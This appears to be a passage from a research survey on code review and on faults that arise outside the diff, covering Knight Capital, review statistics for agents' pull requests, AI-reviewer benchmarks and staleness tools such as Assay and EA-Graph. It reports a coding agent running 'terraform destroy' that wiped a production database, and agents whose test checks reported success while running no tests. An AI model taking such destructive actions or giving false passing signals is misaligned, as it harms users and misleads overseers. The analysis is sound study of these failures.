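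The most quoted figure for infrastructure, that two-thirds of organisations see measurable drift every week, comes from a 2024 report by Firefly, which sells software for managing drift, so it needs some caution. Yang, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents*, give better evidence of the causes, from interviews at a large cloud provider. Engineers bypass Terraform to fix an outage quickly, try out performance settings, or turn on extra logging while they look for a fault. These are sensible changes, but if nobody copies them back into the configuration files, the next Terraform run will undo them. According to *RIVA* (2026), drift can also begin during deployment if a fault in the cloud provider's interface leaves a resource with missing attributes and no error message.

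Bhagvanthakur (2026), in *Demo*, tested a drift detector, tfdrift, on 847 cloud resources. The 62 changes were planted, so the test doesn't measure how often drift happens. Of these changes, 34 were routine automatic adjustments to the number of servers, and only 8 affected security. Filtering by severity cut the alerts from 62 to 17 and kept 7 of the 8 security changes. Missing settings files were a bigger obstacle at first, causing scans to fail in 80% of the test workspaces. Once tfdrift could find these files itself, 85% of the scans worked.

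### Knight Capital's eighth server

Knight lost far more ten months later than it had in the 2011 drill. Its order router, SMARS, split customers' share orders into smaller orders for the exchanges. The New York Stock Exchange was due to start a programme for small investors on 1 August 2012, and Knight wrote new code for SMARS so that its customers could take part.

The new code replaced an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never removed. It also reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting on an order, that had once switched Power Peg on. The flag would select the new programme where the new code was in place, but would still start Power Peg where the old code remained. Power Peg had also become dangerous, because in 2005 Knight had moved the counter that tracked when an order was complete, and nobody had tested Power Peg again.

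From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight. On 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, while the eighth started Power Peg and kept sending orders. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into 4 million trades covering 397 million shares. Knight lost more than $460 million.

Knight's staff then made the problem worse. They suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it was working, so the flag started Power Peg there too. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled", but the firm didn't treat such messages as alerts, and staff missed the warning. The SEC concluded that a written procedure for double-checking the installation could have prevented the loss. Knight later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges (SEC, 2013).

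A perfect review of the new code would not have found the missing server. The order and its flag were the same on all eight machines, but the flag's effect depended only on the code installed on each one.

### A cleanup command on a new laptop

On 26 February 2026, a coding agent deleted the live system of DataTalks.Club, an online course platform, with a command that had been harmless minutes earlier. Alexey Grigorev, the engineer in charge, describes the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*, published under the name alexeyondata. He was using Claude Code to move a second website to Amazon's cloud. Against the agent's advice, he added the website to the Terraform setup that already ran the course platform, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

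Grigorev had recently changed computers, and Terraform's state file was still on the old one. Without it, Terraform had no record of the existing system and planned to create everything again. He noticed the long list of new resources and stopped the run, but by then Terraform had created some duplicates. He asked the agent to find and delete them.

While the agent worked, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new laptop, so that the agent could compare the two sets of resources. The agent unpacked the folder, which replaced the current state file with the old one. It then decided that `terraform destroy` would be a cleaner way to remove the duplicates. This command deletes everything in the state file:

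| State file on the laptop | What `terraform destroy` deletes |
|---|---|
| The new one | The duplicates |
| The old one, after the agent unpacked the folder | The course platform, with its database and network |

Grigorev thought the command made sense and let it run. It erased two and a half years of students' work and the automatic backups. Amazon's support staff found a copy he couldn't see from his account, and restored it 24 hours later. Fortune (2026) also traced the deletion to a small setup mistake on the new laptop.

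Earlier that evening, Terraform's plan had alerted Grigorev to a problem because it listed far too many new resources. A list of what `destroy` was about to delete would have included the production database. But according to his timeline, the command ran with automatic approval, so Terraform didn't wait for anyone to read the list. He now keeps the state file in shared storage, reads every plan himself, and no longer lets agents run Terraform commands.

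### What pinning can fix

A lockfile lists the exact versions that a build should use. HashiCorp's *Plan fails with Error Resource instance managed by newer provider version* advises teams to keep Terraform's lockfile in the repository so that every machine installs the same plugins. This keeps versions from changing unnoticed, but it doesn't help if a publisher withdraws the listed version.

Teams can also pin an image by its digest instead of using a name such as `python:3.13-slim`, which the publisher can point to a newer image at any time. Pinned images can still disappear. Malka and colleagues knew where 3,620 of the 2023 Docker images had been, but could download only 1,541 of them. A pinned version also gets no security fixes, and the literature they reviewed gives contradictory advice about this. One compromise is to pin everything and have a tool propose updates regularly. Each update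 then arrives as a diff that someone can review and test, instead of as an unannounced change in the environment.

Nix extends this to the whole build environment, with a rebuild rate of over 99%. The researchers relied on Nix's public cache for the source code and build tools, so the result depends on that cache staying online. None of these methods would help the shop, because its production limit is not part of the build.

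Infrastructure needs a different approach because engineers will keep making urgent changes by hand. Yang and colleagues built NSync, an agent that reads the cloud provider's log of changes and proposes matching edits to the Terraform files. In 372 test scenarios, it was right on the first attempt 80% of the time, compared with 49% for a general-purpose Claude agent. NSync is useful for a first draft, but a person still has to review the edits.

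### Checks, staged rollouts and rollback

The shop could check the limit when the program starts:

```python
if not 50 <= settings.FREE_SHIPPING_OVER <= 500:
    raise ValueError("free-shipping limit out of range")
```

With the limit at 0, the new version would fail to start, and the operator would find the forgotten placeholder. The check lets a program enforce the reviewer's assumption, but someone has to think of the assumption first. An operator could also change the limit after the program has started. According to HashiCorp, HCP Terraform can repeat a team's own checks periodically after deployment, which would catch a later change, but only after it had taken effect.

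In a staged rollout, the shop would send 1% of its orders to the new version and watch the results. A sudden rise in free shipping would show up quickly and cost little. But a stage reveals only the faults that its own conditions trigger. Knight spread its installation over several days, and the exchange's programme didn't start until 1 August, so the earlier stages ran without the orders that would have exposed the server Knight had missed. During a staged rollout, two versions also run side by side, often with the same database and flags, and both must interpret them the same way.

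Rollback, which reinstalls the previous version, is usually the quickest way to stop the damage, but it is also a transition. If the environment has changed from E to E′ since the release, rollback runs the previous version, S, in E′, and perhaps nobody has tested that combination. Knight's staff went back to code that had been harmless only while no order used the flag. If a release has changed the database schema, the old code may not be able to read the new tables.

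Rollback doesn't restore data either. Reinstalling the old shop code won't recover the postage on parcels already sent, and Grigorev could rebuild his servers from the Terraform files but not the students' homework. He now keeps backups that Terraform doesn't control. Every night an automated job restores one to a new database and queries it to check that the backup works.

An online shop can't freeze its data, because each order changes the database. It also can't control the delivery company's prices, so a reviewer who approves free shipping on orders above 100 dollars because postage costs 5 dollars is relying on a price that could rise overnight. The shop can have a program check the price daily and alert someone when it changes, but the approved code will keep giving free shipping until a person responds.

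## What reviewers miss when the fault lies outside the diff

To catch the shop's free-shipping fault by reading, a reviewer has to review the agent's change after the cents change has landed, open total(), and notice that it no longer returns dollars. Researchers have counted how often anyone reviews agents' changes and tested how well AI reviewers handle bugs that depend on other code. There is much less evidence on whether reviewers notice that the other code has changed.

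### How much review agents' changes get

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) counted the reviews on 33,596 pull requests by coding agents in GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars.

| Reviews on record | Share of agents' pull requests |
|---|---|
| None | 61.4% |
| From AI reviewers only | 22.7% |
| From people and AI reviewers | 12.0% |
| From people only | 3.9% |

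A maintainer can read a change and merge it without commenting, so a missing review doesn't prove that nobody looked. A recorded review may not mean that anyone examined the change closely, because the study counts a bare "lgtm" (looks good to me) as human review, and about 28% of the human comments were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a failed check.

The low figures probably reflect the repositories more than the agents. In repositories that also had pull requests by people, a person visibly took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of people's. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports a similar result: the average project merged 34.5% of agents' pull requests and 30.5% of people's with no human review. It also points out that independence is hard to define here. The person who gave the agent the task is an independent reviewer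 if the agent is the author, but is reviewing their own work if the agent is a tool.

Chung and Hassan (2026), in *Collaborator or Assistant?*, traced 29,585 pull requests from opening to merge or closure. About 77% of those from OpenAI's agent were merged with no recorded review, compared with 35% for Cursor. For GitHub Copilot, 90% went through a review stage. The tools may not be the cause, because the pattern partly reversed in 34 repositories that used both kinds of tool. This study and Duma's both use the AIDev collection, mostly from mid-2025, so they don't confirm each other independently.

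People may work harder on agents' code when they engage with it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. But *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) hand-checked a sample of 364 merged pull requests by agents and found that 79.1% had no visible exchange of feedback and no commits by a reviewer.

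All these figures bear only indirectly on faults outside the diff. Skipping review removes a chance to catch such faults, but for reviews that did happen, GitHub's records don't show which files the reviewer opened. Chung and Hassan note that a 30-second approval and a thorough review look the same in the log.

### What people look at

In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers each supervise agents for about 40 minutes on tasks from their own projects. The developers treated review as a separate stage after the agent had finished. They read the diff, ran the tests and tried out the new feature, and one described looking for "the gap between my intent and the result". Developers in 102 Reddit threads described similar checks, such as whether the agent had added work that wasn't in the plan.

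These checks compare the agent's work with the request. The fault doesn't exist on the agent's branch yet, so the shop's owner could place a 20-dollar test order there, see the postage charge and approve the change. Park and colleagues did not measure how many faults such checks catch.

Reviewers had trouble with context long before coding agents. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) recounts that in 2013, Alberto Bacchelli and Christian Bird found that the main difficulty for reviewers at Microsoft was understanding the change. Farrag examined 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests and found that 6.5% named something that already existed in the repository outside the change. In one case, an agent had edited documentation, and the reviewer suggested giving more prominence to a function defined in a file the agent hadn't touched.

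The true share is probably higher, because Farrag's method misses many references. A reviewer can also check total(), find nothing wrong and leave no comment. But many such comments are suggestions like the one above and don't report a fault. Farrag looked up each name in the version of the repository the author had started from, so the study can't show whether reviewers knew what had changed since.

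In the most relevant experiment with people, from 2019, Baum and Schneider had 50 participants, mostly professional developers, review one small and two larger changes with extra planted defects. Some defects were delocalised, meaning a reviewer could recognise them only by combining separate pieces of code. People with more working memory tended to find more of these, but working memory made almost no difference for other defects. Reviews were much more effective on the small change.

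This fits the shop, where the reviewer has to remember `> 100` while reading `total()` elsewhere. But the code in the experiment didn't change, and even a reviewer with an excellent memory would miss a change made after the review.

### When more context makes reviews worse

An obvious remedy is to show reviewers more of the surrounding code. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) tested this with eight language models on 100 pull requests, using the human reviewers' comments as the answer key. Each model reviewed every pull request in three versions. The first had the diff and a short summary, the second added related code, and the third also added outlines of the tests. A model's score rises when it finds issues the human reviewers raised, and falls when it invents issues or repeats itself.

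| Model | Issues found, diff alone | False comments, average | Score, diff alone | Score, with related code | Score, with tests too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 31.2% | 31.5% | 0.181 | 0.132 | 0.118 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.7% | 22.7% | 0.190 | 0.135 | 0.122 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22.3% | 41.7% | 0.088 | 0.071 | 0.065 |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 19.3% | 0.134 | 0.110 | 0.090 |

All eight models scored lower with either fuller version than with the diff alone. Some of the sharpest drops were on issues that depended on unchanged code in the same file, where the extra code should have helped most. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score on these issues fell from 0.22 to 0.10. Kumar thinks the models lose track of the changed lines when unchanged code appears beside them.

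This result doesn't show that context is harmful in general. Even the fullest context was only about 2,500 tokens, a few pages, and a program had chosen what to include. The models couldn't open another file to follow up a suspicion, and they are well behind current ones.

The choice of context seems to matter more than the amount. *AACR-Bench* (2026) reports that when an automatic search supplies code that has little to do with the issue, the reviewing model reliably catches only problems visible in the diff, such as spelling errors. Selected context did help in *Improving LLM-Based Go Code Review through Issue-List Generation and Context Augmentation* (2026). Combining neighbouring code with similar past changes raised one measure of review quality by 3.76 percentage points when the model listed every issue it saw, but by only 1.16 points when it reported just the main one.

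### AI reviewers with the whole repository

An agent that can search the repository chooses its own context. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested such agents on CRBugBench, a set of real pull requests with known bugs. The benchmark has 1,000 tasks from 98 public repositories and 800 from two private ones at a large company. A human reviewer caught the bug before the merge in half the public tasks, and somebody found it afterward in the rest. The table shows how often at least one of an agent's five top-ranked comments identified the bug.

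| Model | Bugs people caught before the merge | Bugs people found after the merge |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% |

Claude Opus 5 caught 71.9% of the bugs overall, compared with 47.7% for Opus 4.6 five months earlier, so newer models will probably do better still. The study's 50% figure for human reviewers is a result of the benchmark's design, because the researchers put the bugs people had caught in one half and the bugs people had missed in the other. The 82.1% figure for a person and an agent together also depends on this sorting, since it combines all of the first half with the 64.2% of the second that the agent caught.

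Agents' odds of catching a bug were 2.6 times as high when it was visible in the diff, after allowing for the size of the change and other differences. So an agent with a 50% chance of catching a bug that depends on code outside the diff would have about a 72% chance of catching a similar bug visible in the diff. Agents performed up to 25.5% worse on the private repositories than on the public ones. Only 23% of the bugs in the private repositories were visible in the diff, compared with 46% in the public ones, and this difference explained about a fifth of the performance gap.

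In runs with six large models from Anthropic and OpenAI, the agents opened the file with the bug 95.6% of the time, but they commented on that file in only 80.2% of runs and diagnosed the bug correctly in 56.2%. Some relied too much on descriptions of the code. On one task from Selenium, a tool for testing websites, every model accepted a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request's description both stated what it was meant to do. In the shop, the comment `# dollars` beside the stub could mislead a reviewer in the same way.

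Running the code can expose this kind of mistake, but the agents ran it in only about 8% of their steps. When Opus 5 reviewed a change to GitExtensions, a Windows program for working with Git, it installed the build tools and proved that a required file was missing from the finished product. Other models missed this bug.

CRBugBench doesn't measure false alarms. Opus 5 listed about six findings per review, and the benchmark checks only whether one of them is the known bug. The others may be real faults that nobody had recorded, or mistakes that would waste a developer's time.

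### Faults that appear after the merge

A change can pass its own tests and still fail in the wider project, as happened in almost every run of the tasks that Xia, Wu and Park constructed. Measuring how often this happens in ordinary development is harder. In *Beyond Bug Fixes*, Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026) studied 1,210 bug fixes by agents that were merged into Python projects. They ran SonarQube, a program that scans code for known problems, before and after each change. They found that a merge was not a reliable sign of good code. Agents differed in how many new problems they introduced, but most of the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for the size of the changes.

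A scanner of this kind would probably find nothing wrong with the shop's code, since `total(cart) > 100` is an ordinary comparison. Later repairs are better evidence because they show that somebody noticed a problem. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) therefore compares how often merged pull requests from agents and from people need a follow-up fix. Reverts are another possible measure, although *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) warns that they can also result from a redesign or other maintenance.

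Neither measure shows whether the original change was wrong when its author wrote it. The shop's developers would probably repair free shipping by editing ships_free(), and a researcher would count that edit as a follow-up fix against the agent, even though the agent's function was correct on its own branch.

CRBugBench has this problem too. It attributes each bug found after a merge to the pull request that had last touched most of the lines the repair changed. A language model then discards doubtful cases. If the shop's fault got through this filter, a review agent would have to find it on the original branch, where it doesn't exist.

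Industry figures are even harder to interpret. Osmani cites a report on 22,000 developers by Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring software teams. As teams moved from low to high use of AI, incidents per pull request rose by 243% and merges with no review rose by 31%. These totals don't show whether the agents wrote worse code, reviewers missed more, or the larger number of changes clashed more often.

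### The argument for ending human review

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that agents have made mandatory human review unnecessary for most changes. Monperrus says that review serves to find defects, keep style consistent, spread knowledge, and keep the team aware of changes, and that agents can do all of this faster and more cheaply. Monperrus also argues that people were never good at finding deep defects.

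Monperrus also thinks that having agents write code and people approve it is a dead end. People can't read fast enough to keep up, so they approve changes that look right and pass the tests. This gives a false sense of assurance while the queue grows. Developers at large organisations already spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review, and human comments add less as agents catch more problems. Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code.

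The paper presents no new study and relies mainly on SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports for which an agent has to write a fix that passes the project's tests. The share that agents solved rose from under 2% to over 70% in about two years, but this measures how well they write fixes, not how well they judge someone else's. Passing the tests also doesn't guarantee that a fix is right. In the shop, the agent's own test passed while the store mistakenly gave customers free postage.

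CRBugBench tests the argument more directly, with mixed results. At about $3 and ten minutes per review, Opus 5 found nearly two-thirds of the bugs that people had discovered only after merging. That supports Monperrus's low opinion of human review. But Opus 5 missed a fifth of the bugs that human reviewers had caught, and people were better than agents at spotting code that would be hard to maintain. Yang and colleagues conclude that agents can work without human reviewers only on narrow changes where a mistake would do little harm.

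Monperrus points out that a person usually reads the diff, whereas an agent can also read the whole file, the tests and the history of every function the change touches. Few people would open total() on their thirtieth pull request of the day, but doing so takes an agent almost no effort. CRBugBench found that agents nearly always open the right file.

### Do AI reviewers share blind spots?

Osmani objects that separate agents that write, review and judge the same code may all confidently make the same mistake, especially if they use related models. Monperrus acknowledges this risk for security flaws and recommends specialised models for those. To reduce missed defects in general, Monperrus would have several independent agents, perhaps using different models, review each change and agree before it merges.

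Osmani also describes a trial in which an engineer ran four AI review products on 146 pull requests. They flagged 617 separate places in the code. Only one product flagged each place in 93.4% of cases, and all four never flagged the same place. This seems to support using different reviewers, since the products clearly notice different things. But the trial can't show whether they share blind spots, because a bug that all four missed would not be among the 617. The lack of overlap also makes their verdicts hard to combine. If one objection is enough to stop a merge, every false alarm will stop one, but if two reviewers have to agree, the team discards nearly everything they find.

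CRBugBench includes a better test, in which an agent combined three separate reviews into one. The reviews came from either the same model run three times or three different models.

| Review | Bugs people caught before the merge | Bugs people found after the merge | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| One by GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | $1.50 to $2.03 |
| Three by GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.0% | 53.6% | $5.14 to $7.48 |
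| Three by different models | 66.8% | 52.8% | $5.57 to $6.91 |

Three reviews were slightly better than one, but using different models brought no further gain. This suggests the models miss many of the same bugs, although the agent that combined the reviews may also have dropped some correct findings.

AI reviewers that see only the diff or the agent's branch will miss the shop's fault and approve the change, however differently the models were trained, because only S′+d contains the fault. A person shown the same thing would approve it too, so the version under review matters more here than whether the reviewer is a person or an AI.

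Monperrus proposes running the review agents on "every candidate merge". If that means the combined code that a merge queue builds, it would solve much of the problem. The paper also suggests running them on each commit to the agent's branch, which would not solve much of it. The agents would still have to check something outside the diff. One of Bashi AI's engineers found that review mattered when the reviewer did this.

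### An experiment with one diff and two bases

None of these studies isolates the effect of a changed base. Kumar comes closest by showing models the same diff with different amounts of context, but the code behind it stays the same. An experiment could instead keep the diff fixed and change the code underneath, so that the fault is present in only one version. In the shop, it would use these two bases:

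| Base | Colleague's change to total() | 20-dollar order after merging the agent's diff |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Rewrites the sum as a loop, still in dollars | Pays shipping |
| Harmful | Returns cents | Ships free |

Both versions include an edit to total(), so a reviewer can't get the right answer simply by objecting whenever the surrounding code has changed. The diff, title and description are identical, and Git merges both versions cleanly. The researchers would randomly assign each reviewer one of the bases and one of three views: the diff alone, the diff with the full repository, or both of these with a list of changes since the last approval.

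The experiment should measure the share of reviewers who object on the harmful base minus the share who object on the harmless one. A cautious reviewer who objects to 30% of all changes would seem to catch 30% of the faults, but would also block 30% of the sound merges, so the difference would be zero. For reviewers who see only the diff, the difference should always be close to zero, because both bases look the same to them. A clear difference in this group would suggest that the experiment had accidentally revealed which base was harmful. The other two groups would show how much reviewers gain from access to the repository, and how much more they gain from a list of changes.

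The study would need about 95 independent reviews for each combination of base and view, or 570 in all, to reliably distinguish a 50% objection rate from a 30% one. AI reviewers could do these in a day, but recruiting people would be expensive. The researchers would also need many different pairs of changes, since repeated reviews of the same pair reveal little about other code. They could start with the tasks Xia, Wu and Park built around Django functions, or the interfering Java changes Da Silva and colleagues collected. They should record whether each reviewer opened the changed function, to separate those who never looked at it from those who looked but didn't understand it.

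A realistic test would also need many pull requests with nothing wrong. If half the changes contain a fault, reviewers soon start looking for one. At work, such a fault probably turns up in fewer than one merge in a hundred, and reviewers may have stopped looking by then.

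## Working out which approvals and test results a later change undoes

If every merge into the base cancels every pending approval, reviewers spend much of their time rereading changes that nothing has affected. Manji found that at Bashi AI, GitHub dismissed at least 29 approvals only because somebody had merged the base into a branch. If no merge cancels an approval, the shop's free-shipping fault gets merged on an approval given before the cents change.

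Rereading a pull request only after merges that might affect it could save reviewers a lot of time. As a rough calculation, suppose one merge in 200 creates a behavioural conflict with the pull request, and a ten-minute reread catches half of these conflicts. Rereading after every merge would then take about 67 hours for each conflict caught. If a tool could pick out the one merge in ten that touched code the pull request depends on, and all the conflicts were among those, the time would fall to under seven hours. Hossen found a similar proportion, with roughly one commit in ten changing a file that an approved run reads.

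Build programs have long selected tests this way. *Trimming your (build) tree* (kchodorow, 2015) explains that Bazel reruns a test only if something that could change its outcome has changed. According to VirtusLab's *Test Caching*, Bazel computes a key from the test program, the files it uses, the command-line flags and the test environment, and reuses an earlier passing result if the key still matches. Assay, the tool that Tiwari and colleagues released in September 2026, applies the same idea to any claim about code, including a person's approval.

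### Cone hashes

A hash is another name for a digest. Assay uses hashes in five steps:

1. It groups the repository's files into modules, which are directories, and hashes the names and contents of the files in each one.
2. It reads the import statements to build a dependency graph. Module a depends on module b if any file in a imports a file in b.
3. It computes a cone hash for each module, starting with those that depend on nothing else.
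4. When someone claims that a module's tests pass, or that a human approved it, Assay stores the claim with the module's current cone hash.
5. It later recomputes the cone hash. The claim is fresh if the hash is the same and stale if it has changed.

If H is the hash function and module m directly imports modules d₁, d₂ and so on, the formulas are:

- own(m) = H(names and contents of the files in m)
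- cone(m) = H(own(m), cone(d₁), cone(d₂), …)

Each cone(d) already covers everything that d imports, so cone(m) covers m's whole dependency cone. When modules import each other in a circle, Assay would have no module to start from, so it treats the group as a single unit with one cone hash.

Suppose the shop has three modules. The orders module contains total(), shipping contains ships_free() and imports total(), and search imports neither. The reviewer approves shipping on the agent's branch, S+d, and the cents change then produces S′+d. With invented two-character hashes, the result looks like this:

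| Module | Own hash before | Own hash after | Cone hash before | Cone hash after | Claims about it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| orders | 3f | 9c | 81 | e7 | Stale |
| shipping | b2 | b2 | 4d | 06 | Stale |
| search | 5a | 5a | c8 | c8 | Fresh |

If the approval depended only on shipping's own hash, it would still be valid, because that hash is still b2. A hash of the whole repository would cancel the approval, but also every claim about search. The cone hash cancels the right claims but doesn't find the fault. The stubbed test would pass again and produce a new "tests pass" claim for shipping, so the reviewer would still have to read total().

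Tiwari and colleagues prove that cone hashes are sound, meaning that a claim goes stale whenever any module in its cone changes. When orders changes, its own hash changes, and so does its cone hash. The cone hash of shipping is computed from the cone hash of orders, so it changes too. The same happens to every module that depends on orders, directly or indirectly. Adding or removing an import can't keep a claim from going stale, because it requires editing a file, which changes the hash of that file's module.

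They also prove that cone hashes are minimal, meaning that a claim stays fresh if nothing in its cone has changed. This property is close to Hossen's exactness. If the files in the cone are the same, so are their import statements. The cone therefore contains the same modules with the same contents, so its hash is the same. Both proofs ignore the tiny chance that two different inputs share a hash.

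Minimality applies to the contents of files, not to what the code does, so shipping's approval would have gone stale even if the colleague had only corrected a comment in orders.

Before anyone edits orders, Assay can also list every module whose cone hash would change, here orders and shipping. Tiwari and colleagues call this set the blast radius. It shows the author how far the edit could reach, and after the edit, the claims of exactly these modules need checking again.

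### How many claims go stale

To compare the three kinds of hash, Tiwari and colleagues attached one claim to each module in five public repositories. They then picked four modules at random to edit, 100 times for each repository. A hash of the whole repository changes with every edit, so every claim needed rechecking. The table compares the other two kinds.

| Repository | Modules | Rechecked with module hashes | Rechecked with cone hashes | Necessary rechecks that module hashes miss |
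|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gin | 7 | 57.1% | 81.9% | 29.3% |
| Flask | 16 | 25.0% | 66.7% | 45.7% |
| Axum | 90 | 4.4% | 66.3% | 67.6% |
| Express | 35 | 11.4% | 16.6% | 27.8% |
| FastAPI | 195 | 2.1% | 7.9% | 22.7% |

The last column appears to average the share missed in each of the 100 draws. Module hashes look worse in the totals than in that average. In FastAPI they trigger rechecks of 2.1% of claims when 7.9% need it, so they miss about 73% of the stale claims overall. A few draws that hit a central module probably account for most of the missed claims.

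FastAPI's 7.9% is probably too low for everyday work. Most of its modules are documentation examples, so a random edit usually lands on one. Developers work more on the core package, which had 38 commits in the previous 90 days, more than any other module. A change there reaches 177 of the 195 modules. Gin's figure is high partly because it has only seven modules, so editing four of them changes more than half the repository even before counting dependencies. Splitting Gin into smaller modules would lower the figure.

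Even a precise method cancels many approvals if they wait long enough. If each merge has a chance p of touching an approval's cone, the probability that the approval is still valid after n merges is (1 − p)ⁿ. The table gives this probability for the 17 merges in a typical wait at Bashi AI and for the 27,000 at Anthropic's peak rate.

| Chance that a merge touches the cone | Approvals that survive 17 merges | Approvals that survive 27,000 merges |
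|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | Almost none |
| 1% | 84% | Almost none |
| 0.01% | 99.8% | 7% |

A reviewer can ignore the intermediate cancellations and renew the approval once, just before the merge. But at Anthropic's pace, nearly every change would still need another review.

Assay requires human approval only for the riskiest changes. It bases each module's risk score half on its recent commits and half on the number of modules that import it. The smallest changes need passing tests only for the edited modules, while larger ones need them for every module the change could affect. The next level adds a style check, a scan for exposed passwords and an adversarial review, and the highest adds human approval. Under the default thresholds, 149 FastAPI modules can be edited with only their own tests passing, and 8 others need human approval for any edit.

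Tiwari and colleagues describe the thresholds as policy and don't test whether those thresholds send people to the right changes. The cents change would be a hard case because it reaches only two modules. Unless the orders module had a high risk score, Assay would probably require only tests, and the stubbed test would pass.

### Approvals that depend on a single value

If a shop keeps all its settings in one file and approvals are tied to whole files, changing the support phone number would end the approval of ships_free(), even though that function reads only the free-shipping limit. *EA-Graph* (Hsu, Chi and Everett, 2026) avoids this by tying each claim to the specific values and logic it depends on. The tool, released in August 2026, stores a hash of each of these. If the code refers to a value by another name, EA-Graph follows the name back to the original definition, because it could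 otherwise miss a change there.

In their example, a file called `rates.py` holds a base rate of 0.10 and a VIP rate of 0.80, and an agent has verified the price calculation for each. A new version of the file arrives with the same base rate, but the supplier has changed the VIP rate without including the new value. A check on the whole file would withdraw both claims. EA-Graph gives each claim one of three verdicts:

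| Verdict | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Unaffected | Nothing the claim depends on has changed | The base price |
| Affected | Something has changed, and the agent can check the new version | Neither price |
| Unprovable | Something has changed, and the new version isn't available | The VIP price |

With only the first two verdicts, an agent would have to guess about the VIP price. An unprovable claim doesn't mean the code is wrong, so the program can keep using 0.80 until somebody finds out the new rate.

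Hsu and colleagues tested EA-Graph on seven generated programs, each with 96 behaviours in 12 modules. An agent maintained a TypeScript version of a Python program that it could read but not run. The researchers then replaced the Python program with a new version, without any history for comparison. They changed about 18 data definitions, swapped the order of two steps and withheld three definitions. The agent had to give a verdict on each of the 96 behaviours. A check by file would have flagged about 88 of them, although only about 17 were affected.

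There were 42 sessions, one for each combination of program, model and type of record. The table gives median scores, where 1 means the agent withdrew all the right claims and no others.

| Record from earlier sessions | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| EA-Graph | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Prose notes | 0.270 | 0.971 |
| None | 0.286 | 1.000 |

Haiku, the smaller model, scored higher with EA-Graph than with either alternative on all seven programs (p = 0.0156 for each comparison). The result for Sonnet was inconclusive because Sonnet often got a perfect score without help. It could work out what had changed by comparing the new Python program with its own TypeScript version. The prose notes gave Haiku no detectable advantage over having no notes. They listed all 96 claims and where the agent had checked them, but not the values it had checked them against.

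The test was easy for EA-Graph, because the researchers had generated the programs and could give it a complete list of what each behaviour used. In 13 of the 14 sessions with EA-Graph, the agent's answer was the tool's list. In the other, Haiku rejected most of a correct list and scored 0.364. An agent that knew which claims to withdraw could still fail to repair the code. In one session, Haiku identified all 17 changed behaviours and then broke the whole program.

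### Claims in agents' instruction files

Many projects have a context file, such as `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, which agents load at the start of every session. It contains claims about the code, such as where the tests are, but usually no hash for detecting when a claim is out of date.

In *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, Ghimire and Damian (2026) followed such claims through the histories of more than 3,000 open-source projects. They found 44,732 that named a file or folder that existed when the claim was written. Of these, 1,151 later went stale, a rate of 0.99 per 100 claims per month, so a project with the median of nine such claims would get about one stale claim a year. Developers or their agents fixed 61% of the stale claims, mostly in the same commit that moved the code. The rest had been wrong for a median of 59 days when the study ended.

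The study followed files for a median of only 67 days, so the rate over several years could be quite different. It also counted a claim as stale only if the path had disappeared. A context file with the line "total() returns dollars" would be wrong after the cents change, even if every file it mentions still existed. Claims about behaviour may go stale more often than claims about paths.

Ghimire and Damian also checked 184 rules about which parts of a project may import others. At least 33 were already broken when written. In one file, a rule barred agents from importing MUI, a library for building web pages, while the code still had 132 such imports. A cone hash wouldn't catch this, because it can only show whether the code has changed since someone made the claim, not whether the claim was true.

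Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, tested what agents do when a context file contains an outdated claim. In one project, pyflow, the file still gave a test command for a folder that had moved. Agents used the old path in 78 of 80 runs. In 19 of the 40 runs with Claude Sonnet 5.5, the agent's first check of its fix ran no tests. Agents often piped the output through a second command, and the shell reported success because that command succeeded. They usually recovered within a few steps and fixed the bug, but none corrected the context file.

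A record based on the reported success would have stored "tests pass" for a run that had no tests. Assay also stores the number of tests that ran, when it can read this from the output. If fewer ran than before, it doesn't accept the "tests pass" claim unless a person has approved the change.

### Dependencies missing from the graph

Assay's soundness proof assumes that the dependency graph is complete. Assay finds imports by reading the source code, so it can miss a module that the program selects at run time. If the shop read the name of its pricing module from a settings file, an edit to that module might not change shipping's cone hash.

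Two pieces of code can also affect each other through shared data, as the price lookup and the bulk update do in Xia, Wu and Park's example. If those functions were in separate modules and neither imported the other, adding the bulk update wouldn't make a claim about the lookup stale.

There are no published figures for how many dependencies Assay misses, but research on choosing which tests to rerun gives an idea of the difficulty. In *Names Are All You Need*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2026) compared three methods on 500 commits from ten Python projects, running the tests to find out which test files each commit actually affected.

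| Method | Test files skipped | Commits with no affected test missed |
|---|---|---|
| BabelRTS, which reads imports from the source | 28.4% | 76.6% |
| EkstaP, which also includes hidden and run-time imports | 7.4% | 100% |
| NameRTS, which follows names | 69.9% | 99.6% |
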